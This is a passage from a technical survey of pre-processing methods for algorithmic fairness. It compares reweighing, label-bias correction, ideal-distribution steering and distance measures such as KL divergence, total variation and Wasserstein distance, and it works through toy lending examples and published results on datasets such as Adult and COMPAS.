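Weights that balance loan repayment between groups don't balance employment or income, so a user can't reuse them to predict a different label. The reweighted data may also stop being fair if the population changes. Soen and colleagues cite a result by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no useful general-purpose representation of the data stays fair under every possible shift, though they note that the guarantees of in-processing methods can fail in the same way.

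Reweighing, the reductions approach and Zeng and colleagues' methods all need group labels for the training data. This can be an obstacle, since European data protection law restricts the collection of sensitive information. Reweighing and the reductions approach don't need the labels at prediction time, but group-specific cut-offs do.

These methods require very different amounts of training. Reweighing needs one training run and influence weights need two. Zeng and colleagues adjusted t 15 times in their experiments, but did so during the network's training to avoid restarting it each time. Exponentiated gradient may need dozens of full runs, which is manageable for a decision stump but very slow for a large model. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, avoid retraining by correcting the outputs of an already trained classifier.

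### Networks that fit every example

Large neural networks can often fit every label in their training data. Their weighted training error is then zero for any weights, so changing the weights doesn't favor one such network over another. The weights can still affect the path of training, but this effect can fade. For a linear classifier on data that it can separate perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the same boundary for any positive weights.

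Constraints on the training predictions have a similar problem. A network that fits every training label has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap on the training data is zero. The auditor then has no violation to penalize, and the reductions approach becomes ordinary training, even if the gap on new cases is large.

Demographic parity is different, because a network that reproduces unequal base rates violates it. The auditor keeps raising the penalty for the violation, but the predictions don't change while δ_B stays above −1. Once δ_B falls below −1, a positive prediction has the lower loss even for B's negatives, so the algorithm relabels all of them as positive and the network approves everyone in B. The final mixture can have equal approval rates on the training data, but it does so by giving some of B's members positive predictions at random rather than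 by finding the most promising applicants.

Weights matter again if something stops the network from fitting every example, such as ending training early or penalising large parameters. An auditor could also measure violations on data the network has not seen. Zeng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested networks with only two or three layers. Their results show that weights can work for small networks on tabular data, but not whether they work for networks large enough to memorise the training set.

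## Nearby distributions on which fairness costs no accuracy

If the records are correct, any classifier that closes the demographic parity gap in the toy population gets at least nine of the 100 people wrong. But suppose nine of B's 24 recorded defaulters actually repaid. Both true base rates are then 0.5, so a classifier that predicts every true label has no gap and makes no mistakes. Measured against the records, its accuracy is 91%, while a classifier that reproduces the records scores 100% despite getting nine people wrong.

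Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, express this idea in causal terms. They imagine a world in which group membership has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. In that world, base rates are equal across groups, a classifier can satisfy several normally conflicting fairness measures at once, and making it fair does not reduce its accuracy. They justify the equal base rates by assuming that the recorded differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

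The argument is more convincing for recording errors than for the effects of past discrimination. A clerk who records a repayment as a default has made the record wrong. But if discrimination left someone too poor to repay, the default really happened, and a lender that relies on labels from the imagined world will lose the money it lent.

Leininger and colleagues adjusted US mortgage data to approximate the fair world they define and found that fairness and accuracy no longer conflicted on the adjusted data. This is weak evidence that the adjustment removed only bias, because erasing a real difference between the groups would also remove the conflict.

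### What biased labels hide

Routine checks can miss label bias. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to the biased labels, meaning its probabilities matched the recorded rates. Comparing its predictions with the records would therefore not have revealed the bias.

Corrupted labels can even make a model look fairer when it has become less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline part of a picture, after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% lowered the measured gap between subgroups from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points. The gap against the clean labels, which nobody would have outside an experiment, rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

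Some measures stay correct on average under some kinds of bias. If the records miss a random fifth of B's repayments, the recorded repayments are still a random sample of all B's repayments, so B's measured true positive rate is right on average. But the missed repayments are counted as defaults, so B's measured accuracy and false positive rate are wrong on average.

### Recovering the true labels with exponential weights

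Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to recover the true labels from biased ones. They assume that the true labels are fair by some chosen measure, and that whoever recorded them tried to be accurate but was biased. Formally, the recorded labels are assumed to be the closest to the true ones in KL divergence among all labels with a given amount of bias.

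This is the projection problem from the maximum entropy method, applied to each person's chance of a positive label. Its solution is again an exponential tilt, which can be reversed:

true(y|x) ∝ recorded(y|x) × exp( λ c(x,y) ).

Here x is a person's features, including their group, and c expresses the fairness measure. For demographic parity in the toy population, c(x,1) is 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33 for members of B and −1 for members of A, and c(x,0) is zero. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of repayment by one factor for everyone in B and by another for everyone in A.

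With λ = 0.498, the factors are 3.2 for B and 0.61 for A, and both base rates become 0.42. In B, the chance of repaying rises from 50% to 76% for account holders and from 15% to 37% for other members. In A, it falls from 80% to 71% for account holders and from 20% to 13% for other members.

The user doesn't know λ in advance, so the algorithm finds it by retraining repeatedly, as the reductions approach does. After each run, it raises a group's multiplier if the group's rate of positive predictions is below the overall rate, and lowers it if above. It then gives the group's positive examples a weight of m/(1 + m) and its negative examples a weight of 1/(1 + m), where m is the exponential of the multiplier.

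In the toy population, the final weights are 0.76 and 0.24 in B, and 0.38 and 0.62 in A. Kamiran and Calders compute the shift in log-odds from the base rates, whereas Jiang and Nachum tune it to the classifier's predictions. The weights have the same form as those of Zeng and colleagues, who accept the recorded labels and give up accuracy for fairness, but here they are supposed to correct a mistake in the labels.

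The weights also change how much each combination of features counts. Jiang and Nachum prove that this does no lasting harm if the classifier is flexible enough, the chances vary smoothly with the features and the multipliers are right. The classifier then approaches the true labels as the data grow. Their bound shrinks very slowly, though, in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)) for n examples and D features. With ten features, halving it takes about 17 million times as much data. (They also prove a version that depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be lower.)

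### Tests on five datasets and on handwritten digits

Jiang and Nachum ran 100 rounds of the algorithm with logistic regression on five datasets, using four fairness measures. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows some of their results for demographic parity. Each cell gives the error rate, followed by the violation.

| Dataset | No correction | Separate cut-offs | Jiang and Nachum |
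|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.15%, 0.117 | 16.60%, 0.013 | 16.51%, 0.004 |
| COMPAS | 31.49%, 0.205 | 32.53%, 0.020 | 35.44%, 0.016 |
| German Credit | 24.85%, 0.077 | 24.85%, 0.035 | 25.15%, 0.014 |
| Communities and Crime | 11.62%, 0.421 | 32.06%, 0.065 | 30.06%, 0.011 |

These results can't test the theory, because the error rates are measured against the recorded labels, which are biased according to the theory. The extra errors on COMPAS could be real mistakes or corrections of biased labels, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

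In a further experiment, Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with known true labels, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". They then required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the correct rate. It reached 97.00% accuracy on the true labels, compared with 88.18% without a correction and 97.85% for a classifier trained on the true labels.

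The result is impressive, but the corrupted labels don't fit the method's assumption. A labeller who followed it would never call a clear 7 a 2, because the true probability is essentially zero and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The method therefore tolerates at least one other kind of bias. It also had two advantages that a lender would lack, since Jiang and Nachum supplied the true rate of 2s and about 80% of the images of every other digit still had the right label.

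### Can anyone check the assumption?

The recorded data alone can never disprove the assumption. We can tilt any set of recorded probabilities until the base rates are equal and treat the result as the truth. The recorded probabilities are then automatically the closest to that truth among those with the same amount of bias. Because every dataset fits the assumption, a good fit is no evidence that the correction is right.

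Checking this assumption requires true labels for a sample of people in each group, for example from a careful second assessment. If the assumption holds, the recorded and true log-odds differ by the same amount for everyone in a group. Simple under-recording violates it. Suppose a random fifth of B's repayments go unrecorded. Someone with a true repayment chance of 0.9 then has a recorded chance of 0.72, which divides the odds by 3.5, while someone with a true chance of 0.2 has a recorded chance of 0.16, which divides the odds by only 1.3.

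In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did. The flipped labels mainly lowered the group's true positive rate.

The version for equal opportunity has another weakness. It should compare true positive rates based on people's true labels, but the algorithm has to use the recorded labels. If a classifier reproduces the recorded labels, its measured true positive rates are equal across groups, so the algorithm makes no correction, however biased those labels are.

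Even the right correction may not make decisions fair. In the toy population, the best classifier is still the savings-account rule.

### Distributions that are fair at every cut-off

Sharma and colleagues ask which data distributions make the best classifier itself fair. They call a distribution "ideal" if, for every weighting of the errors, the classifier with the lowest expected loss has no gap between groups. With two labels, weighting the errors amounts to choosing a probability cut-off, so the best classifier on an ideal distribution must be fair at every cut-off. For example, if a missed positive is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best classifier predicts a positive whenever the probability of one is above 25%.

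For equal opportunity, this means the positives in both groups must have the same distribution of predicted chances. The base rates must then match too. Among people with a chance p, there are (1 − p)/p negatives for every positive, so if nobody's chance is exactly zero, the positives' chances determine how many negatives a group has. The negatives' chances must also match, so an ideal distribution satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds as well.

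Proposition 3.3 in their paper turns the definition into three conditions for a single feature that follows a normal distribution within each combination of group and label. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of a group's positives, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of its negatives. Three quantities must be the same in both groups:

- the distance between the means, (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁
- the ratio of the spreads, σ₁/σ₀
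- the odds of a positive label.

According to the proposition, a distribution is ideal if and only if it meets these conditions, but the "only if" part has a small gap. If high scores indicate repayment in one group and low scores indicate it equally well in the other, a classifier that uses group membership is just as fair. The distances then have opposite signs, so only their sizes need to match.

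### What reweighing leaves unchanged

Suppose the lender in the toy population uses a credit score instead of savings accounts. People who repay have an average score of 70 in A and 60 in B. People who default have an average of 50 in both groups, and all four standard deviations are 10. The standard deviations meet the condition on spread, but the groups differ in the distance between the means (two standard deviations in A and one in B) and in the odds of repayment (1 in A and 0.25 in B).

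| Distribution | B's mean scores (repaid, defaulted) | Base rates (A, B) | Distance between means (A, B) | True positive rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60, 50 | 0.50, 0.20 | 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.19 |
| After reweighing | 60, 50 | 0.41, 0.41 | 2, 1 | 0.79, 0.55 |
| Nearest ideal, changing only B's scores | 64.1, 47.2 | 0.41, 0.41 | 2, 2 | 0.79, 0.79 |

Reweighing fixes the odds and narrows the equal opportunity gap from 0.65 to 0.24. It can't close the rest of the gap because it leaves the average score and spread of each combination of group and label unchanged, so the score still separates good borrowers from bad ones less well in group B. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their method as a second stage that changes the features after reweighing has balanced the labels.

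### Searching for the nearest ideal distribution

They look for the ideal distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original, putting the new distribution first. For normal distributions, changing a combination's mean from μ to μ′ and its standard deviation from σ to σ′ costs

(μ′ − μ)²/(2σ²) + (σ′² − σ²)/(2σ²) + ln(σ/σ′),

multiplied by that combination's share of the data.

The problem is easiest if only the disadvantaged group, B, changes, which the paper calls "affirmative action". B's new standard deviations and the distance between its means must then both be γ times A's, for some γ. For any γ, the best position for the two means has a simple formula, and the best γ solves a quadratic equation. In the example, γ is 0.846, so B's standard deviation falls to 8.5. The change adds 0.025 nats of KL divergence to the 0.046 from reweighing.

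If A's scores are also allowed to change, the divergence from this stage falls to 0.019 nats. The distance between the means becomes 1.73 standard deviations in both groups, up from 1 in B but down from 2 in A. Both true positive rates are then 0.74, so part of the equality comes from making the score less informative about A.

This version is harder to solve because each constraint multiplies γ by other unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. With one feature, Sharma and colleagues try many values of γ and solve an easy problem for each. With many features, γ becomes a matrix, and for 100 features it has 5,050 separate entries, far too many for a grid search. For data that don't follow a known family of distributions, there is no simple list of conditions to impose.

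Their Proposition 4.4 also limits how unfair the ideal distribution's best classifier can be on the original data, putting its equal opportunity gap at no more than √(8 × KL). This limit fails for small groups. Suppose both groups in the example already have a base rate of 0.41 and B is 2% of the population. The divergence is then 0.0017 nats and the limit is 0.12, but the actual gap is 0.18. The proof treats a true positive rate as if it were an average over the whole population, but changing a small group's data can greatly change its true positive rate while barely affecting the overall distribution.

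### Simulations and language-model representations

One of the simulations by Sharma and colleagues starts with equal base rates, so reweighing would do nothing.

| Change to the data | Lowest possible error rate | Equal opportunity gap | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged group only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All four combinations | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
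| Matching the groups' means | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Both ideal distributions nearly eliminate the gap and the errors, while matching the means slightly increases the gap and the errors. The remaining gaps should be exactly zero in theory, so they are probably numerical errors. The error rates apply to the altered data, in which the feature separates the labels better than in the original data. A divergence of 0.81 nats is also about 18 times the 0.046 nats for reweighing the toy population.

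For a more realistic test, Sharma and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of online biographies labeled with each person's occupation and gender. The language model Llama-2 7B turned each biography into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier predicted the occupation from those numbers. They calculated ideal means and variances for each combination of occupation and gender, then shifted and rescaled the representations to match, which is called steering.

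Steering narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates for every occupation, and often matched or beat two earlier steering methods, LEACE and MiMiC. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.79 for all the steering methods. The paper shows the gaps only in a chart, without error bars because limited computing power allowed only a few runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

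The experiment also departs from the theory. To keep the problem convex with many occupations, Sharma and colleagues took the ratio of the genders' spreads from the occupation with the smallest gap and used it for all the others. The resulting distribution is therefore not guaranteed to be the nearest ideal one.

They also steered a language model's film reviews towards a joyful tone, which had worked less well for horror films than for comedies. Moving the steering vector for horror reviews part of the way towards its ideal version helped, but replacing the vector completely made steering less effective.

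### Accuracy on the people a lender serves

An ideal distribution removes the trade-off between fairness and accuracy on its own data, but a lender has to serve the original population. In the credit-score example, the best classifier on the third distribution approves members of B with scores above 57.2 and classifies about 85% of B correctly. Applied to B's real scores, the same cut-off gives a true positive rate of 0.61, still well below A's 0.79. It matches the recorded labels for about 73% of B, while rejecting everyone in B would match them for 80%.

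Biased labels might explain part of that loss. But even if B's true base rate were 0.41, the classifier would classify only 70% of the group correctly, because the real score is less informative about B than the altered score.

Changing new applicants' scores in the same way doesn't solve the problem, because the change depends on the label. Someone in B with a score of 55 would get 59.9 if they were going to repay and 51.4 if they were going to default. The first is above the cut-off and the second is below it, so the lender would have to know the outcome before making the prediction. The formulas for the biographies also depend on each person's true occupation.

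The method also changes the data about people. In the example, it raises the average score of B's repayers from 60 to 64 and lowers that of its defaulters from 50 to 47. Jiang and Nachum prefer reweighting because, they argue, changing labels or features may have legal implications as a form of training on falsified data. Correcting the scores would be justified if the scoring system had mismeasured B in just this way. Minimizing KL divergence can't show whether it did, because it only finds the smallest change that meets the conditions.

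Real features also rarely follow normal distributions. Whether someone has a savings account is a yes-or-no attribute, and many columns in Adult and German Credit are categorical. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest first transforming the data into a more convenient form. They add that the guarantee of exact fairness becomes approximate with finite samples, because the means and variances can only be estimated.

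### Data meant to be fair for every task

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that it is essentially impossible for a data manager to release data that are fair for any later use. Here, a representation is any transformed version of the features that users see in place of the originals, and it is fair only if every classifier built on it is fair.

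A change in who applies can break a guarantee of demographic parity. Only rules that approve everyone or no one are fair for every possible set of applicants. The savings-account rule, for example, approves all of A and none of B if a bank branch serves only account holders from A and people without accounts from B.

Their main theorem keeps the population fixed and considers two labels, such as repaying a loan and having a job. Suppose that a representation allows perfect predictions of both. A user could then apply the employment rule to loans, or the loan rule to jobs. If both uses satisfy equalised odds, the two groups must have equal base rates for both labels. So if the base rates differ for either label, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalised odds. (There is a trivial exception if one label is the exact opposite of the other, such as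 "repaid" and "defaulted".)

*Fair Representation* (2021) gives a weaker guarantee of approximate fairness for unknown tasks. It guarantees exact fairness only when the usual conflict between fairness measures disappears.

Sharma and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by offering a weaker guarantee. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users, who may choose any classifier, from accuracy-driven users, who choose the one with the fewest errors. An ideal distribution protects only against unfairness by accuracy-driven users, including those who weight some errors more than others, and only for one label and one population. A lender who wanted to discriminate could still train on ideal data and reject everyone in B.

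## What KL divergence does and does not say about lost accuracy

Most of these methods come with a figure in nats for how far they move the data. These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the methods measure distances between different pairs of distributions. Even if they were comparable, a small figure wouldn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, because KL divergence sets only a very loose limit on how much accuracy a classifier can lose.

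### Two directions and three reference points

| Method | Divergence | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | KL(data‖new) | Original data |
| Boosted density estimation | KL(data‖new) | Original data |
| Maximum entropy | KL(new‖prior) | Fair prior |
| FairProj | KL(fair weights‖boosting weights) | Current boosting weights |

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. On Adult, the divergence between the data and the perfectly fair starting distribution of boosted density estimation is 0.094 nats with the data first and 0.130 nats with the starting distribution first.

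The distribution that KL divergence is measured from can matter more. The method minimises divergence from the fair prior, which has little to do with accuracy on the original data. For the toy population, the maximum entropy result is very close to the fair prior but 0.23 nats from the original data.

FairProj's reference point changes from round to round and equals the original data only in the first, when every example still has the same weight. In the second round of the toy example, the projection moves the weights 0.068 nats from that round's reference point. But ordinary boosting has already moved them 0.223 nats from the original weights by concentrating on mistakes, and the projected weights are 0.341 nats from the originals. Asiaee and Aryan count only the projection, which makes sense for comparing FairProj with AdaBoost but doesn't measure how far the training weights are from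 the original data.

Published KL divergences differ even for the same method on the same dataset. Celis and colleagues report 0.24 nats for maximum entropy on Adult, while Soen and colleagues report 0.182 with the same main settings. The two teams put the distributions in opposite orders when computing the divergence, treat missing records differently, and compare against different parts of the data.

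### The most accuracy that a divergence allows

Once the original data are one of the two distributions, there is a general link to accuracy. Let g be the classifier with the lowest error on the new distribution and h the one with the lowest error on the original data. No classifier's error can differ between the two distributions by more than their total variation distance, TV. Therefore

error of g on the data ≤ error of g on the new distribution + TV
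≤ error of h on the new distribution + TV
≤ error of h on the data + 2 TV.

The middle step holds because g is the best classifier on the new distribution. The other two use the same inequality as FairProj's edge transfer bound, once in each direction. Pinsker's inequality then gives

lost accuracy ≤ 2 TV ≤ √(2 KL).

The argument also works if g and h are only the best classifiers of a limited type, such as decision stumps. Total variation is symmetric, so either order of the KL divergence gives a valid bound, and a user can take the smaller bound.

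On Adult, the exact variant of boosted density estimation with a perfectly fair start has a reported divergence of 0.122 nats. At that divergence, the formula allows an accuracy loss of up to √0.244 ≈ 0.49, or 49 percentage points. Soen and colleagues observed a loss of 1.8 points.

A limit of 49 points on lost accuracy rules out almost nothing, since predicting a low income for everyone on Adult is only about 4 points less accurate than using the tree trained on the original data. The formula would exclude a loss that large only if the divergence were below 0.0009 nats, but reweighing Adult already produces a divergence of about 0.025 nats. Above 0.5 nats, the formula allows a loss of 100 points, so it places no real limit on the loss.

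### Decisions change only at the cut-off

The limit is loose because KL divergence adds up every change in probability, while a classifier's accuracy depends only on its decisions. Two small examples show how much the two can differ for a lender who approves anyone more likely than not to repay.

In the first example, half the applicants have a high credit score and a 90% chance of repaying, and the other half have a low score and a 10% chance. Someone reweights the records until the chances are 60% and 40%. The best rule on the new data is still to approve the high scorers, so the lender loses no accuracy.

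In the second example, all applicants look alike and 52% of them repay. The best rule is to approve everyone, which is right 52% of the time. Reweighting the records then lowers the repayment rate to 49.9%. The best rule for the reweighted data is to reject everyone, which is right for only 48% of the original applicants.

| | KL(data‖new), nats | Loss that the formula allows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
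| Chances move from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% | 0.226 | 67 points | 0 points |
| Chance moves from 52% to 49.9% | 0.0009 | 4.2 points | 4 points |

The first example has about 250 times the KL divergence of the second but loses no accuracy. The second loses nearly as much accuracy as its limit allows, so a limit calculated from KL divergence alone could hardly be tighter.

The exact loss of accuracy depends on who crosses the cut-off. If a person's original chance of a positive label is p, approving them is right with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p. Reversing the better decision therefore lowers the chance of being right by |2p − 1|. The total loss is the average of this reduction over the whole population, counting zero for everyone whose decision stays the same. People near the cut-off change sides easily, but each of them adds little to the loss.

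### Splitting the cost into group shares, base rates and features

The chain rule shows which part of a divergence can change decisions. The fair starting distribution for Adult, with perfect parity, is a convenient case because the dataset's totals for sex and label are enough to compute every term. Men make up 0.668 of the data and women 0.332, and the starting distribution gives each group half:

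group shares: 0.668 ln(0.668/0.5) + 0.332 ln(0.332/0.5) = 0.058 nats.

Men's base rate stays at 0.304, so it adds nothing. Women's rises from 0.109 to 0.304, and the divergence between the two rates is

0.109 ln(0.109/0.304) + 0.891 ln(0.891/0.696) = 0.108 nats,

which the chain rule multiplies by women's share of the data:

base rates: 0.332 × 0.108 = 0.036 nats.

The starting distribution keeps the observed mix of other features within each combination of sex and label, so those features add nothing to the KL divergence, which totals 0.094 nats.

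More than half of this divergence comes from changing the relative size of the groups, which doesn't alter the best decisions of a flexible classifier that can use sex as a feature. Consistent with this, balancing only the group sizes on Adult did not reduce accuracy in Celis and colleagues' experiments.

The ratios between groups that Soen and colleagues published allow the same calculation for the other cases they tested on Adult and COMPAS. The first three numeric columns describe the starting distribution, and the last two give their results for the exact variant after 32 rounds of boosting.

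| Data and groups | Group shares | Base rates | Total | Reported KL | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.094 | 0.122 | 1.8 |
| Adult, race | 0.279 | 0.004 | 0.283 | 0.292 | 0.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.135 | 1.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.202 | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.288 | 0.9 |

(The last row uses Celis and colleagues' representation rate of 0.24. Soen and colleagues print 0.443, probably a misprint for 0.243.)

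The Adult dataset, reweighted by race, has the largest KL divergence and the smallest loss of accuracy. About 85% of the people in it are white, so equalising the groups takes a large change in weights, but the base rates need only a small correction for a small group. Across the four cases in the table, the base-rate term tracks the loss of accuracy much more closely than the total divergence does. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the losses on COMPAS are close in size to the variation between folds. Still, the base-rate term is the better first check for an early warning about accuracy.

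Knowing where the change lies also gives much better limits. For the fair starting distribution on Adult, and a classifier that can use sex, they are:

| Basis of the limit | Largest possible loss (points) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the whole distribution | 43 |
| Total variation of the whole distribution | 34 |
| Total variation within each sex | 13 |
| Base rates and the cut-off | 9 |

The third limit comes from applying the general argument to men and women separately. The distribution for men doesn't change. For women, the total variation distance equals the change in base rate, 0.195, so the loss is at most 0.332 × 2 × 0.195 = 0.129.

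The last limit on lost accuracy uses the shift in log-odds. Raising women's base rate multiplies every woman's odds of a high income by 3.56, so the best decision changes only for women whose original chance was between 0.22 and 0.50. Women's average chance is 0.109, so at most half of them can have a chance of 0.22 or more. Reversing the decision for one of these women lowers the chance that it is correct by at most 1 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.56. Women make up 0.332 of the data, so the loss in accuracy is at most 0.332 × 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.093.

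The group sizes and base rates are enough to compute this limit before training a model. An estimate of how many women have chances in that range would lower it further. Real classifiers may also lose accuracy for other reasons that none of these limits covers, such as training on a small synthetic sample.

### Noise from small samples

Published divergences are estimates from samples and are usually too high. A random sample of n records from a distribution over K possible records has an average divergence from that distribution of about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. The approximation is rough when many of the possible records are rare.

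Soen and colleagues measured divergence on held-out data. Their version of COMPAS has 144 possible records and 5,278 defendants, about 1,056 of them in each test fold. Chance differences in the test fold add about 0.07 nats to the measured divergence, and those in the training data add another 0.02. For COMPAS by race, they explain most of the difference between the calculated 0.035 nats and the reported 0.135, so more than half of the reported figure is probably unrelated to fairness. On Adult, which is much larger, chance differences add only about 0.03 nats.

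German Credit resembles the Dutch census in this respect. With sex as the protected attribute and no uniform part in the starting distribution, its boosted data were 1.245 nats from the held-out data, but the unaltered training data were already 1.178 nats away. The difference of about 0.07 nats is well within the variation between folds. The boosted data's divergence is best compared with that of the unaltered training data, a figure that published tables usually omit.

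### How empty cells can dominate the result

Much of the German Credit figure probably comes from records that appear in the test set but not in the training set. In their main experiments, Soen and colleagues replace the zero probability of such records with 10⁻⁹. A test fold has 200 borrowers, so each one has a probability of 0.005. If they used the same replacement here, a single borrower with a new combination of features adds

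0.005 × ln(0.005/10⁻⁹) = 0.077 nats.

That is about three times the KL divergence from reweighing all of Adult. Fifteen such borrowers would produce almost all of the 1.178. If the constant were 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁹, each would add 0.054 nats, and the fifteen together would add 0.81 instead of 1.16. The choice of constant alone would change the result by about a third of a nat.

When the new distribution comes first in the KL divergence, the problem arises for records missing from the data. Celis and colleagues give each of these a probability of about 10⁻⁷ in the data distribution. Half of their fair prior is uniform, so on Adult, which has 504 possible records, the prior gives each missing record a probability of about 0.001. If a tenth of the possible records were missing, they would have 5% of the prior's weight and add about 0.46 nats to the divergence, more than a third of the 1.23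 nats that Celis and colleagues report for the prior. A small change in what counts as a possible record would also change the divergence.

On the large version of COMPAS, where most possible records are missing, Celis and colleagues replaced KL divergence with a comparison of the old and new data's covariance matrices, which record how attributes vary together. This measure didn't track accuracy either. With race as the protected attribute, reweighing had a matrix difference of 0.88, less than half of maximum entropy's 1.9, but its classifier was right only 41% of the time, against 63% or 64%. Something may have gone wrong in that run that the matrix difference didn't reveal. Reweighing should preserve the group shares, but the representation rate fell from 0.06 to 0.01.

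### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation avoids the problem with empty cells. A test borrower with a new combination of features adds at most 0.005 to it, whether zero is replaced by 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹. It also gives a tighter limit on lost accuracy, because that limit doesn't require Pinsker's inequality. But like KL divergence, it doesn't show how much decisions change. As in the toy population, balancing only the group sizes on Adult gives the same total variation as the full fair starting distribution (0.168), although only the second changes women's base rate.

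Neither measure depends on how similar two records are. Shifting weight from a borrower aged 41 to an otherwise identical borrower aged 42 counts as much as shifting it to someone with nothing in common. Wasserstein distance does take similarity into account. The user chooses a distance between each pair of records, and the measure is the smallest total of weight times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between any two different records is 1, the result is total variation. *AdapFair* (2024), which uses Wasserstein distance to compare classifier scores between groups, notes that it stays well defined when two distributions have no outcomes in common.

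*FairWASP* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) chooses weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance from the original data while keeping each group's base rate within a permitted ratio of the original overall rate. Solving this directly would take a variable for every pair of records, or about 2.4 billion for the Adult dataset. The dual problem is far smaller, as in the maximum entropy method. With two groups and two labels, it has four variables after removing redundant constraints.

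Its solution also gives every record a whole-number weight. Each original record starts with one unit of weight, and the dual variables penalize violations of the fairness constraints. Given these penalties, each unit goes to its optimal destination, which may be the record where it started. A record's final weight is the number of units that end up there. The user can therefore delete the records with weight 0 and duplicate those with weight 2 or more. This works with any learning procedure, including nearest-neighbour methods, and avoids the random variation that comes from resampling in proportion to fractional weights.

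Xiong and colleagues go further and argue that whole-number weights are as good as fractional ones. Their proof assumes that no unit has two equally good destinations, which they expect to be true almost always. This assumption can fail, as it does in the toy population, where 100 whole records can give both groups a base rate of exactly 0.41 only if one group disappears, while fractional weights reach parity easily. Such ties are typical when the best solution has to split a record. Whole-number and fractional weights differ little in practice if the constraint has some slack and the dataset is large.

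A small Wasserstein distance guarantees similar averages for any function that changes gradually from one record to the next, but a classifier's error jumps between 0 and 1 at the cut-off, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Xiong and colleagues accordingly offer the guarantee as an intuition for why accuracy should not fall much. If all the attributes are yes-or-no and changing one moves a record a distance of at least 1, the Wasserstein distance is at least as large as total variation, so twice the Wasserstein distance is again a valid limit on lost accuracy. With continuous features, there is no such limit in general.

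The choice of distance can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose we measure distance in the toy population by the average number of attributes changed per person. The smallest change that reaches exact parity, allowing fractional weights, moves 10.7 people's worth of weight from A's repayers to B's repayers with the same savings-account status. Its distance from the data is 0.107, compared with 0.126 for reweighing. But reweighing is closer in KL divergence, at 0.042 nats compared with 0.066, with the data as the first argument. The savings-account rule is still the most accurate classifier after either change, so neither reduces accuracy.
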